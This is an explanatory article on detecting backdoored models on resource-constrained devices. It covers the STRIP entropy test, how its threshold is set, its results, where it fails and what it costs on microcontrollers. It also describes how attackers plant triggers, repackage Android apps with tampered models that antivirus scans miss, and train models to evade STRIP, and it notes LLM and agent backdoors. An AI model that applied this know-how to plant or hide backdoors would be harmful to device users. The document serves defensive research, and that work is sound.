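# Detecting backdoored models on resource-constrained devices: what lightweight tests cost and what they catch

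## What is a backdoored model, and what can the owner of a small device check?

A backdoored model, or "Trojan" model, is a machine-learning model in which someone has planted hidden behaviour. It works normally until an input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose in advance, and then it gives the answer the attacker wanted. Backdoors are hard to detect on phones, embedded boards and microcontrollers because these devices often run models that somebody else trained, and most detection methods need data and computing power that the owner does not have. Tests that need less of both exist, but each relies on assumptions about what the owner can see, what the device can compute and what the attacker did.

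### A stop sign with a sticker

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built an early backdoored model that recognises American traffic signs. Its core is a classifier, which takes a picture x and returns a list of class probabilities F(x), one number for each class, adding up to one. The class with the highest probability becomes the label. For a photograph of a stop sign, a model with the classes "stop", "speed limit" and "warning" might return 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01, so the device reports a stop sign.

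Gu and colleagues planted the backdoor by adding pictures to the training set that showed a stop sign with a yellow square on it, about the size of a Post-it note, and were labeled "speed limit". The yellow square is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target class, the label that the attacker wants the model to give to inputs that contain the trigger. Training adjusts the model's weights until its answers match the labels, right or wrong, so the same weights encode both the ordinary task and the attacker's exception.

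A model trained without the backdoor got 90.0% of clean signs right, averaged over the three classes, and the backdoored one got 89.3%. The backdoored model labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed limits. This is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence.

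Ordinary accuracy testing does not reveal the backdoor. A buyer typically holds back some labelled pictures, measures the model's accuracy on them and accepts the model if the figure is high enough. Those pictures contain no yellow squares, so the test never triggers the backdoor, however many pictures the buyer uses. The buyer also can't detect the 0.7-point gap in accuracy without a backdoor-free version of the model to compare against, and a version with a flower as its trigger scored 90.2%, slightly above the backdoor-free model. In a version with a picture of a bomb as its trigger, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A buyer who checked each class separately might have been suspicious, but a class can be weak for many reasons other than a backdoor.

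The owner also cannot find the trigger just by trying out stickers, because its shape, colour, size and position are unknown, and it may not be a sticker. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists faint changes to pixels and ordinary attributes of a scene as other possible triggers.

### How a bad model reaches the device

Training is expensive, so many developers pay someone else to do it. They send a description of the network and get back trained weights, in which a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor. Others download a ready-made model and retrain part of it for their own purpose, but retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored model for American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on Swedish signs without the trigger. The new model got 74.9% of clean Swedish signs right but only 61.6% of those with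 the trigger.

They also examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of such models, and found 22 entries with no checksum to confirm that the file was the original. Another model's checksum did not match its file. That model had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. These observations are from 2017 and cover one collection, but the weakness is general. A checksum protects only people who check it, and a dishonest uploader can supply a valid checksum for a backdoored model.

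In the third route, the attacker plays no part in training the model. They take a finished app, alter the model inside and redistribute the app, for instance through an unofficial store. Models are often easy to extract. According to figures from Sun and colleagues, cited in *NeuroDeX* (2025), 41% of machine-learning apps did nothing to protect their models, and outsiders could still extract 66% of the protected models.

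In *SoK*, a survey of AI on phones, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who tampers with the model fairly realistic, because every copy of the app contains the model file. They are more doubtful about an attacker who controls the inputs, because the user normally decides where to point the camera. A backdoor attack requires both tampering with the model and controlling its inputs. But the second condition is easier to meet when the model processes images of the outside world, because the attacker can put the trigger on something the camera will see, such as a road sign, without access to the phone.

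### Evidence from Android apps

Two studies tested the tampering route on real apps. In *DeepPayload*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) collected 43,507 apps from Google Play: the 20,000 most downloaded, the 2,000 most downloaded in each category, and 1,871 found by searching for terms such as "classifier". Of these, 116 contained a model in the format of TensorFlow or its mobile version, TFLite. The researchers' automatic tool put a backdoored model into 54 of the 116. They counted an attempt as successful if the app still ran without crashing. Twenty-one of the 54 had more than 100,000 downloads. The altered apps included payment apps and a traffic-sign detector, which reported a stop sign with a sticker as a "no stopping" sign. VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus engines, flagged none of the altered apps, presumably because the attack doesn't change the program code.

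Among the 62 failures, 34 apps had some protection against repackaging. Most of the other 28 used file formats or input types that the tool did not support, though a more patient attacker could add that support.

Two widely quoted figures from this study need careful reading. The reported success rate of 93.5% is the overall accuracy of the attack's trigger detector on photographs from 30 volunteers, with and without triggers, and it is for the easiest trigger, an alert icon on a phone screen. The detector found 89.3% of the icons, 73.2% of face masks and 58.1% of handwritten letters. Li and colleagues measured the added delay of less than 2 milliseconds on a server, where MobileNetV2, a common small image model, went from 28.7 to 29.6 milliseconds per picture. The delay on a phone may well be longer, but an increase of about 3% would be hard to notice on any device.

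The attack adds an extra branch to the model's structure, which anyone who opens the file and knows what to look for can see. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, avoided adding a branch. They made the extracted model trainable again, retrained it on altered pictures and converted it back, with the same layers as before. Their trigger is a faint change to the pixels that differs from picture to picture.

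Their sample began with 38,387 image-related apps from Google Play and 360 Mobile Assistant, a Chinese app store. Sixty-six contained a total of 89 models, 40 of which were image classifiers. The researchers attacked the 11 whose purpose and class labels they could work out. On average, the attack lowered clean accuracy from 91.22% to 91.15% and had a success rate of 96.38%. The clean accuracy of one model, which recognises traffic signs, rose from 96.64% to 99.63%, so an owner choosing between the two files by accuracy would have picked the backdoored one. The increase was probably due to the many good pictures used in the retraining.

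Eleven models is a small sample, and the attack was not always so hard to notice. When Wei and colleagues tried it on MobileNetV2 with ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, clean accuracy fell from 68.07% to 61.27%. They also altered image files digitally, which is easier than making a camera capture a faint pattern. Both studies counted apps that an attacker could alter. Neither looked for existing backdoors, so they do not estimate how common backdoored models are.

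### Three classes of device

Small devices vary widely. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of machine learning on microcontrollers, gives specifications for five typical machines.

| Device | Class | Memory | Storage | Clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Galaxy S24 | Phone | 8 GB | 512 GB | 3.2 GHz |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | Embedded board | 8 GB | up to 2 TB | 2.4 GHz |
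| CY8CPROTO-062-4343W | Microcontroller | 1 MB | 2 MB | 150 MHz |
| NUCLEO-L4R5ZI | Microcontroller | 640 KB | 2 MB | 120 MHz |
| DISCO-F746NG | Microcontroller | 340 KB | 1 MB | 216 MHz |

The phone and the board are similar, but the microcontrollers are far more limited, especially in memory. Their clocks run 15 to 27 times slower than the phone's, while their memory is 8,000 to 24,000 times smaller, so memory runs out first. MobileNetV2 has about 3.5 million weights. Even after quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, it takes 3.5 MB at one byte per weight and does not fit into the storage of any of the three microcontrollers. A single colour picture of 160 by 160 pixels takes 77 KB, nearly a quarter of the smallest memory in the table. A microcontroller may therefore be unable to run a test that keeps several altered copies of a picture at once, which a phone can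 do easily.

The classes also differ in power supply. A microcontroller in a health monitor or a factory sensor may have to run for a long time on a small battery, and each extra computation drains that battery sooner. On a phone, the test draws on the same battery as everything else, but the user recharges it. A board like the Raspberry Pi often has a permanent supply, so the limit is usually time.

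Phones are also quickly becoming more capable. Current ones contain chips made for neural networks, and Huang and colleagues point to versions of Google's Gemma 4, a generative model, that run on phones. What a phone's owner can check increasingly depends more on what they know about the model than on what the hardware can compute. The small models that run on microcontrollers can be backdoored too. Huckelberry and colleagues note that backdoors work on LeNet-5, a very small network by today's standards.

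### What the defender has to work with

The checks a defender can run depend on their access to the model. A developer who builds a model into a product has the model file, while the user of a finished app may see only the label on the screen. Access is called black-box when the defender sees only the model's outputs, and white-box when the defender can also see the weights and inner activations. Even with black-box access, a defender who sees all the class probabilities learns much more than one who sees only the label.

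Having the model file gives the owner less than full white-box access. Phones use formats designed for running a model, which leave out the machinery for computing gradients. Gradients show how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly, and several detection methods depend on them. Converting the file can often restore them. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a systematic review by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), describes a tool called REOM that converted 92.6% of 244 real TFLite models into a form with gradients. REOM was built to study attacks, but a defender with a laptop could also use it.

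The defender usually has the model and a few clean samples, meaning inputs known to carry no trigger. For the traffic-sign model, these could be a few dozen photographs the owner took of unmarked signs. The defender normally cannot get the training data, and so cannot search it for odd labels. The defender also has no graphics processor (GPU) for heavy computation and no triggered examples, because only the attacker knows the trigger. Li and colleagues objected that the defences of their time did not suit models already on devices, because they needed either further training or a large set of test samples.

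Little research addresses this defender. In the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, about half of the defence papers deal with model theft, compared with roughly a quarter of the attack papers. The survey by Huang and colleagues lists a single defence against backdoors on phones, MMGuard, which does not look for backdoors. When the app starts, MMGuard compares a fingerprint of the model file with the one the developer recorded, and stops if they differ. The check takes 449 milliseconds on average and would catch a swapped model, unless the attacker has also disabled the check. It would miss a backdoor introduced during training, because the developer would have taken the fingerprint from the backdoored file.

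### Run-time tests and model scans

Tests for backdoors come in two kinds. A run-time test checks each incoming input while the model is in use. STRIP, the best-known example, alters the input in several ways and measures how much the output changes. A model scan examines the model itself once, before or between uses.

Run-time tests and scans fail in different circumstances. A run-time test can examine the real trigger during an attack, but it has to run on the device for every input, fast enough to keep up. Its work is naturally measured in forward passes, each of which is one run of the model on one input. If a test needs ten extra forward passes, the device does eleven times the work for each picture, even if no attack ever comes. A scan can take minutes or hours, and it can run on another machine if the owner can copy the model file, but it has to find signs of a backdoor without ever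 seeing the trigger.

Huckelberry and colleagues prefer to deal with the backdoor before the model goes onto a microcontroller. They consider checks during use less suitable because these need extra computation and memory. They base this judgement on general principles, and they list as open questions whether such checks are feasible on microcontrollers and what resources they would need.

Both kinds of test have two error rates. The false alarm rate is the share of clean inputs, or clean models, that the test flags. The miss rate is the share of triggered inputs, or backdoored models, that it passes as clean. Most tests compute a score and compare it with a threshold, so the owner can move the threshold to lower one rate at the expense of raising the other.

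Even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms. If the traffic-sign model handles ten pictures a second and its run-time test has a false alarm rate of 1%, the driver would get six false alarms a minute on a road with no stickers. Similarly, if a scan has a false alarm rate of 5% and one model in a thousand has a backdoor, then out of a thousand models the scan would flag about 50 clean models and, at best, the one with the backdoor.

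The owner can estimate a test's false alarm rate but not its miss rate. Clean samples give a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. With a hundred samples and a true rate of 1%, the owner should expect one false alarm but could easily see none or three. Estimating the miss rate requires triggered inputs or models known to be backdoored, and the owner has neither. The owner therefore depends on miss rates measured by researchers who planted their own backdoors and counted how many the test missed. Those rates may not apply if the real attacker used a different method.

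## How does the test that perturbs an input and measures entropy work?

The entropy test perturbs each incoming picture in several ways and measures how uncertain the model's predictions become. If another traffic sign is overlaid on a photograph of a stop sign, the prediction should become less certain. If the stop sign carries the yellow square, a backdoored model should still predict "speed limit" with near certainty, because the square outweighs everything else in the picture. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) built a run-time test on this difference in *STRIP*, short for "strong intentional perturbation". An attacker wants a trigger that works on any input, and the test exploits that reliability. It needs class probabilities and a set of clean samples but not the model's weights, so black-box access is enough.

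### From a picture to a single number

When a picture x arrives, STRIP makes N replicas of it, draws N images at random from the clean samples, and blends each replica with one of them. The blend is a weighted sum of the two pictures, pixel by pixel, so both stay partly visible. The model runs on x itself, which gives the answer the device will use, and on each of the N blends. For blend number n, the model returns M class probabilities, p₁ to p_M, and STRIP computes their entropy:

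Hₙ = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p_M log₂ p_M)

This is zero when one class has a probability of 1. It reaches its maximum, log₂ M, when all classes are equally likely, which is 1.58 for three classes and 3.32 for ten. STRIP then averages over the blends:

H = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N) / N

If H is at or below a threshold, STRIP flags x as triggered.

This example uses invented numbers for the three-class traffic-sign model, with N = 3. It lists probabilities in the order stop, speed limit, warning.

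| Blended with | Clean stop sign | Entropy | Stop sign with yellow square | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another stop sign | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.02, 0.97, 0.01 | 0.22 |
| A speed limit sign | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 1.49 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.16 |
| A warning sign | 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 | 1.18 | 0.01, 0.97, 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Average (H) | | 1.20 | | 0.20 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the clean sign passes and STRIP flags the one with the square.

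Gao and colleagues explain that blends of a clean digit get many different labels, while blends of a triggered digit all get the same one. Their formula, however, averages the model's uncertainty about each blend and doesn't measure whether the blends agree with each other. Suppose the model had labelled the three clean blends "stop", "speed limit" and "warning" with complete certainty each time. All three entropies would be zero despite the different labels, and STRIP would flag a clean sign. The entropy of the averaged probabilities would reflect this variety, because it equals H plus a term for the disagreement between blends, which STRIP leaves out. The test therefore depends on blending to make the model less certain, and a model that is overconfident about everything will cause false alarms.

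### Setting the threshold and choosing N

The owner can set the threshold using only clean samples, though this leaves the miss rate unknown. They run the test on clean inputs, calculate the mean and standard deviation of the entropies, and choose an acceptable false alarm rate. Gao and colleagues assume that clean entropies follow a normal distribution, so a false alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. For one of their handwritten-digit models, the mean was 0.196 and the standard deviation 0.074. The threshold is therefore 0.196 − 2.33 × 0.074 = 0.024, close to the 0.026 they report.

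The normal curve is an approximation, and it is least reliable in the low tail, where the threshold lies. For the same model, a false alarm rate of 0.05% would require a negative threshold, but entropy cannot be negative. Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) dropped the assumption of normality in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*. Their version, STRIP-ViTA, extends the test to text and audio and sets the threshold by rank, so the 20th lowest entropy among 2,000 clean inputs gives a 1% false alarm rate. Ranking needs more data, because with 50 clean samples even the lowest entropy corresponds to a rate of 2%. An owner with a few dozen photographs therefore has to rely on the normal curve or accept a rough threshold.

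With enough samples, the chosen false-alarm rate holds on new inputs. *IDEA* (2026), a study of agents that operate software through its graphical interface, set STRIP's threshold for 1% false alarms on 1,000 clean steps and measured 1.1% on another 1,000. Each model needs its own threshold. In the 2019 picture experiments, the thresholds for 1% false alarms ranged from 0.0235 to 0.38.

The images used for blending don't have to resemble the model's usual inputs. In the STRIP-ViTA experiments, Gao and colleagues blended traffic signs with photographs of animals and vehicles, in both directions, and detected every triggered input. An owner can therefore blend with any available pictures and keep the scarce clean samples for setting the threshold.

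The number of replicas, N, matters because H depends partly on which images STRIP happens to draw. That part of the spread in H shrinks with the square root of N, so using ten times as many replicas cuts it to about a third. The rest comes from real differences between pictures, and adding replicas doesn't reduce it. Gao and colleagues recommend raising N gradually until the standard deviation of the clean entropies hardly changes. For their traffic-sign model this happened at about N = 10, where every triggered input still had a lower entropy than every clean one. Using 10 replicas instead of 100 saves 90 forward passes per picture.

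### The original results

Gao and colleagues planted backdoors in models for three standard image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). The models had about 81,000 to 308,000 weights, so at one byte per weight they would fit in a microcontroller's storage. For each trigger, the researchers tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered inputs with N = 100. They call the false alarm rate the false rejection rate (FRR) and the miss rate the false acceptance rate (FAR), so FAR is easy to misread as "false alarm rate".

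| Pictures | Trigger | Mean clean entropy | Threshold for 1% false alarms | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Nine-pixel square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST | Heart shape | 0.189 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small pattern | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large pattern | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% |
| GTSRB | Small pattern | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% |

With a false alarm rate of 1%, STRIP missed 1.85% of inputs carrying the MNIST square trigger (37 out of 2,000), although Gao and colleagues write that this rate always kept misses below 1%. To get below 1% there, the owner has to accept 3% false alarms, which lowers the miss rate to 0.75%. The claim holds only as an average, since the overall miss rate of 0.46% that they give elsewhere is the average of 1.85% and three zeros.

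The results with no misses are convincing, though with 2,000 inputs the true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. In some cases, the entropy gap between clean and triggered inputs was very large. With the small pattern on CIFAR-10, the lowest entropy for a clean input was 0.029, and the highest for a triggered input was below 10⁻⁸.

The test missed fewer triggered inputs on deeper models. On CIFAR-10, it missed 0.6% at a 1% false-alarm rate on a shallow model with two convolutional layers, and none on the eight-layer model. The shallow model classified only 70% of clean pictures correctly. On MNIST, switching to an eight-layer model cut misses for the square trigger from 1.85% to zero. Gao and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise the trigger more firmly and that blending changes their predictions on clean inputs more easily. This is a drawback for small devices, which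 tend to run shallow models. Some misses were harmless, because the trigger had stopped working. The researchers examined ten missed inputs from the shallow model, and six no longer received the target label.

The researchers planted the backdoors in all these models themselves. For STRIP-ViTA, Gao and colleagues also tested a public traffic-sign model that another group had backdoored, using a white two-by-two-pixel square as the trigger. The test missed 7.30% of triggered inputs at 3% false alarms and 5.95% at 5%. Gao and colleagues point to the attack's relatively low success rate of 97.44% as an explanation. But failed attacks can account for at most 2.56 percentage points of the misses, so at the 3% setting at least 4.7% of triggered inputs fooled the model and got past the test. The paper's summary nevertheless states that the test always achieved 0% false alarms and 0% misses on pictures.

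### When the trigger does not dominate

STRIP relies on the trigger determining the model's answer no matter which picture the test blends it with. This assumption can fail if the blending damages the trigger or if the trigger's effect depends on the rest of the picture.

Gao and colleagues tested whether STRIP still worked when they made the small CIFAR-10 trigger pattern between 50% and 90% transparent. At 90%, where a person can barely see the pattern, STRIP missed 0.10% of triggered inputs at a 0.5% false alarm rate. They also laid a large Hello Kitty picture over the whole image at 70% transparency. STRIP caught every case, although the entropy gap narrowed, with the highest triggered entropy at 0.0024 and the lowest clean entropy at 0.0035. Detection changed little when they put ten different triggers into one model, whether the triggers led to ten target classes or all to the same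 one.

STRIP did less well in later tests with faint triggers. In *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), it caught 96.32% of triggered inputs on CIFAR-10 but 73.95% on GTSRB and 63.40% on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. The paper attributes the misses to blending, which mixes the trigger with other pixels so that a weak trigger no longer controls the model's answer. In *NCCR* (2025), STRIP's detection scores against BadNets, the patch attack by Gu and colleagues, were 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on GTSRB. They fell to 0.74 and 0.71 when a faint image covered the whole picture, and to between 0.63 and 0.68 for two subtler attacks.

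The broadest recent comparison is in *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which ran STRIP against nine attacks and measured AUROC. This is the probability that the test rates a randomly chosen triggered input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect test scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

| Attack | Kind of trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 0.64 | 0.95 |
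| Trojan | Patch tuned to the model | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Blend | Faint image over the whole picture | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Ada-Patch | Patches meant to be hard to detect | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Ada-Blend | Faint image meant to be hard to detect | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| IAD | Different pattern for each input | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| WaNet | Slight warping of the whole picture | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| TaCT | Works only on some source classes | 0.46 | 0.43 |
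| SSDT | Works only on some source classes, different pattern for each input | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Average | | 0.69 | 0.77 |

STRIP easily detects IAD's trigger even though the trigger changes from picture to picture. Detection depends on whether the trigger pattern still controls the model's answer after blending. WaNet slightly bends the picture instead of adding a separate pattern. STRIP does no better than chance against it, probably because blending in a second, unbent picture hides the bending.

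TaCT and SSDT violate the assumption in the other way. Their triggers work only on pictures from certain classes, called source classes. Gao and colleagues had already tried such a backdoor on CIFAR-10, with seven source classes, including cats and dogs, and "horse" as the target class. It succeeded on 98.20% of triggered pictures from the source classes but on only 19.7% of triggered ships and 12.4% of triggered trucks. When STRIP blends a triggered cat with a truck, the result is only partly a cat, so the trigger becomes less effective and the entropy rises. The clean and triggered entropies still had visibly different distributions, which a defender with some triggered examples could have used. The owner of a small device has no such examples, and Gao and colleagues accept that STRIP is not effective here.

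A related attack gives every class its own target, so that the same trigger turns a "1" into a "2" and a "2" into a "3". The model's prediction then also depends on the rest of the image, so blending in another image changes it. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) reports that STRIP caught at most 53% of triggered inputs in such attacks, even with the threshold set for 15% false alarms.

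The figures for plain patches are harder to reconcile. On CIFAR-10, STRIP scored 0.99 on BadNets in *NCCR* but 0.64 in the comparison by Le and colleagues, who used a different model. The trigger may explain some of this, since STRIP's two worst results in its developers' own tests also came from tiny white squares. The testers' motives may also have affected the scores, because *NCCR* and *TED++* each propose a new detector and use STRIP as a baseline, which left little reason to tune it carefully. I would put more weight on failures that recur across studies and have a clear mechanism, such as those involving warping and source classes, than on any single score.

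The original evaluation was also easy by present standards, though typical. In *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers had tested over 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, mostly with simple, visible patches. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet, which has larger and more varied photographs. STRIP was among the three defences most often used for comparison. Abad and colleagues did not rerun STRIP, but many of the 15 defences they reran worked on MNIST and failed on ImageNet.

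### An attacker who knows about the test

An attacker who expects STRIP can train the model so that blends of triggered inputs produce uncertain predictions, as blends of clean inputs do. Gao and colleagues tested this attack, which they called entropy manipulation, on CIFAR-10. It still succeeded on 99.95% of triggered inputs, and clean accuracy was 86.61%. The entropies of clean and triggered inputs became similar, so STRIP no longer worked as a check on individual inputs.

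Gao and colleagues reply that the manipulation can be detected from the entropies of clean inputs, which no longer followed a normal distribution and were always above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes. The average entropy was 1.11 for the model with the same trigger and no manipulation. An owner who calculates clean entropies to set the threshold would see this before using the model, without needing any triggered inputs. Gao and colleagues found the same abnormal distribution on GTSRB.

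This is a good answer to the attack they tried, but it turns STRIP into a check of the whole model, so the owner needs to know what entropies a clean model would have. An owner who rejected every model with high entropies on clean inputs would reject some harmless ones. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) examined models trained to perform well on all subgroups of their data, and found no threshold at which STRIP caught triggered inputs without also flagging clean ones. This is probably because such training uses strong regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely and leaves it less confident about all inputs. A more careful attacker might also aim for ordinary entropies, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

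### Text and sound

Text can't be blended the way images can, so STRIP-ViTA replaces words. For each replica, it replaces a random 70% of the input's words with the most characteristic words from a clean text. The rest of the test stays the same. Gao and colleagues tried it on film reviews, which the model classifies as positive or negative, and on consumer complaints in ten categories.

| Text and model | Misses at 3% false alarms | Misses at 1% false alarms |
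|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, LSTM | 2.05% | 7.10% |
| Complaints, LSTM | 3.50% | 19.6% |
| Complaints, convolutional network | 0.15% | 6.10% |

An LSTM is a network that reads a text word by word. The paper's headline figure for text is an average miss rate of 1.1% at 3% false alarms, which matches the average of 2.05% and 0.15% but leaves out the 3.50%. The average across all three models is 1.9%. The miss rates also get much worse when the owner wants fewer false alarms, unlike those of most of the picture models.

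The result for film reviews depends on drawing the replacement words only from the opposite class, which reduced misses from 10.3% to 2.05%. The reviews fall into only two classes, so a random replacement text often belongs to the same class as the input and barely changes the model's output.

Word replacement can also remove the trigger. The film-review trigger had seven words in fixed positions, and if each has a 30% chance of surviving, about 92% of replicas contain at least one. A single-word trigger would survive in only 30% of replicas. Misses fell as Gao and colleagues made the trigger longer. However, their one-word trigger was also less effective, with an attack success rate of 69.86%, while almost all the longer ones exceeded 97%.

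For sound, STRIP-ViTA adds another recording to the input, just as it adds another picture to an image. Gao and colleagues tested it on one-second recordings of spoken digits, with a burst of noise as the trigger. At a 3% false-alarm rate, it missed 5.30% of triggered inputs with one model and 5.45% with another. The paper's headline figure of 3.55% is for the first model only and excludes triggered recordings that failed to produce the target label. That exclusion is reasonable, but the second model's rate stays at 5.45% with it. *SpeechGuard* (2026) uses the same method in its defence for speech recognition, with a threshold estimated from clean recordings.

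Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, retested STRIP on a model that recognises 251 speakers, with N = 10 and seven attacks. STRIP easily caught triggers that add a sound to the recording. For a steady tone, an environmental noise and an ultrasonic signal, the AUROC was at least 99.97% and the equal error rate (the rate at the threshold where both error rates are equal) was below 1%. Triggers that transform the whole recording were much harder to catch. For one that imitates the echo of a particular room and another that changes the emotional tone of the voice, the AUROC was about 76% and the equal error rate about 30%. STRIP fails here for a reason similar to why it fails on warped pictures. The added speech has no echo, so it dilutes the trigger along with everything else.

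The test also works poorly on models that do more than classify inputs. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) tried a version on large language models with a backdoor that makes them comply with harmful requests. It added text to each prompt and compared the model's output probabilities before and after. The scores for triggered and clean prompts overlapped heavily, perhaps because such a trigger changes the model's general behaviour rather than forcing one particular answer. With the software agents in *IDEA*, STRIP caught 93.7% of steps where the trigger was a patch on the screen, but at most 16.9% for any other kind of trigger. Those rates include steps where the agent did not act on the trigger, so some misses may have been harmless.

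## What does the entropy test cost on constrained hardware?

Almost all of STRIP's computation comes from running the model once on the original picture and once on each of the N blends. Researchers usually quote a timing from a graphics processor, which runs ten blends almost as quickly as one picture. A microcontroller has to run them one after another, so a test with ten blends makes each picture take about eleven times as long.

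### Counting the work

Suppose one forward pass takes time t, and making a blend and computing its entropy takes time b. A processor that handles one picture at a time then needs, for each tested picture,

T = (1 + N) × t + N × b

Without the test, classifying a picture takes only t, the compute for one forward pass. Blending two colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels takes about 6,000 multiplications, two for each of the 3,072 numbers in a picture. In *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems*, Zhang, Wijerathne and colleagues (2026) count 12.5 million multiplications in one pass of a small image classifier for microcontrollers, so each blend adds about 0.05% of a forward pass. The owner can therefore ignore b, the compute for one blend. With the test, classifying a picture takes close to 1 + N forward passes, or 11 for N = 10 and 101 for N = 100.

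In measurements first presented in 2022, Zhang and colleagues found that microcontrollers draw nearly constant power while running a model, so energy use is proportional to running time. A test that takes eleven times as long uses about eleven times as much energy.

The slowdown is elevenfold for both large and small models. It rarely matters when a model runs in a millisecond, but it often does when a model takes a second.

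### Why the published figure is lower

Gao and colleagues timed STRIP on their traffic-sign model, a 20-layer network (ResNet20), with N = 10. Making the ten blends took 0.1 milliseconds and running the model on them took 6.025, so the test took 6.125 milliseconds. Ordinary inference took 4.63. A device that classifies the picture and then tests it therefore needs 10.755 milliseconds, 2.32 times as long as without the test. Gao and colleagues describe STRIP as 1.32 times longer than ordinary inference, which counts only the time the test adds.

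Other papers repeat this figure in different forms. *MISA* (2021), which introduces a competing run-time test, reports that STRIP is 1.32 times slower than inference. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the test takes more than six times as long as running the model. The latter figure doesn't match the measurement, and may come from reading 6.125 milliseconds as a multiple.

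The ten blends took only 1.3 times as long as one picture because the GPU, a Tesla K80, processed them as a batch. A GPU has thousands of arithmetic units, and a single small picture leaves most of them idle. Much of the time goes to starting each layer's computation and fetching the weights, which the GPU does once per batch. Gao and colleagues used a batch size of 32, so all ten blends fitted into one batch. If a batch takes a fixed time plus a constant time per picture, their two timings imply a fixed time of about 4.5 milliseconds and only 0.15 milliseconds per picture. Two measurements can't confirm this formula, but they show that an extra picture adds little time on such hardware.

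A microcontroller has little idle capacity for batching to use. On an Arduino Nano board, Zhang and colleagues found that an image classifier processing a single picture already used 84.2% of the processor's peak arithmetic rate, so even perfect batching could recover only the remaining 15.8%. Gao and colleagues also suggest running the blends in parallel on separate copies of the model, but a chip with one core would have to run the copies one after another.

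The hardware can also change which test looks faster. *MISA* reports that its own method takes about 91 times the inference time, while STRIP takes 1.32 times. With N = 100 and pictures processed one at a time, STRIP would add 100 forward passes, so its large advantage depends on both the GPU and the small N.

### Estimates for microcontrollers

There seem to be no published timings of STRIP on a Raspberry Pi, a Jetson (Nvidia's small GPU board) or a microcontroller, although CLEANN, a test that works within a single forward pass, has been measured on embedded hardware. The gap is not surprising, since Huckelberry and colleagues counted around 347 publications on machine-learning models, hardware and software for microcontrollers from 2015 to 2023, and only 9 on security. The figures below are therefore estimates, calculated by multiplying published figures for one forward pass by 1 + N.

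The most useful figures come from MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark for very small models run by the industry consortium MLCommons. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* page, it measures the latency of a single inference, which the estimate needs. Its image task requires ResNet-8, an eight-layer network, to classify CIFAR-10 photographs with at least 85% accuracy. Gao and colleagues also tested STRIP on CIFAR-10, with a model of similar accuracy.

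Plumerai (2022), which makes software for running models on small chips, lists the official results for a Cortex-M4 processor at 120 MHz. This processor is on the NUCLEO-L4R5ZI, one of the typical microcontroller boards in the survey by Huckelberry and colleagues. One forward pass took between 173.2 and 389.5 milliseconds, depending on the software. With the fastest software, the test would take 1.9 seconds per picture with ten blends and 17.5 seconds with a hundred. With the slowest, it would take 4.3 and 39.3 seconds.

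ResNet-8 is also a light model. ResNet20, which Gao and colleagues timed, needs about three times as many multiplications, so testing it with ten blends on the same chip would take roughly six seconds, a thousand times longer than on the K80.

Energy figures are less consistent. MLCommons reports that inference on devices of this class typically draws less than 50 milliwatts. At 50 milliwatts, a forward pass of 173.2 milliseconds uses 8.7 millijoules, which is within the range of 0.1 to 10 millijoules per inference that the survey *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025) gives for the benchmark models. The figure for a whole board may be higher. Zhang and colleagues measured 5.1 millijoules for a speech model that ran for 46.2 milliseconds, an average of 110 milliwatts.

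Newer chips with a neural network accelerator need much less time and energy. In *Benchmarking Energy and Latency in TinyML*, Bartoli, Veronesi and colleagues (2025) ran the same benchmark model on one such microcontroller, the STM32N6. The forward pass alone took 0.235 milliseconds and 71 microjoules. The full process, including loading the picture from external storage and sending out the result, took 1.79 milliseconds and 277 microjoules.

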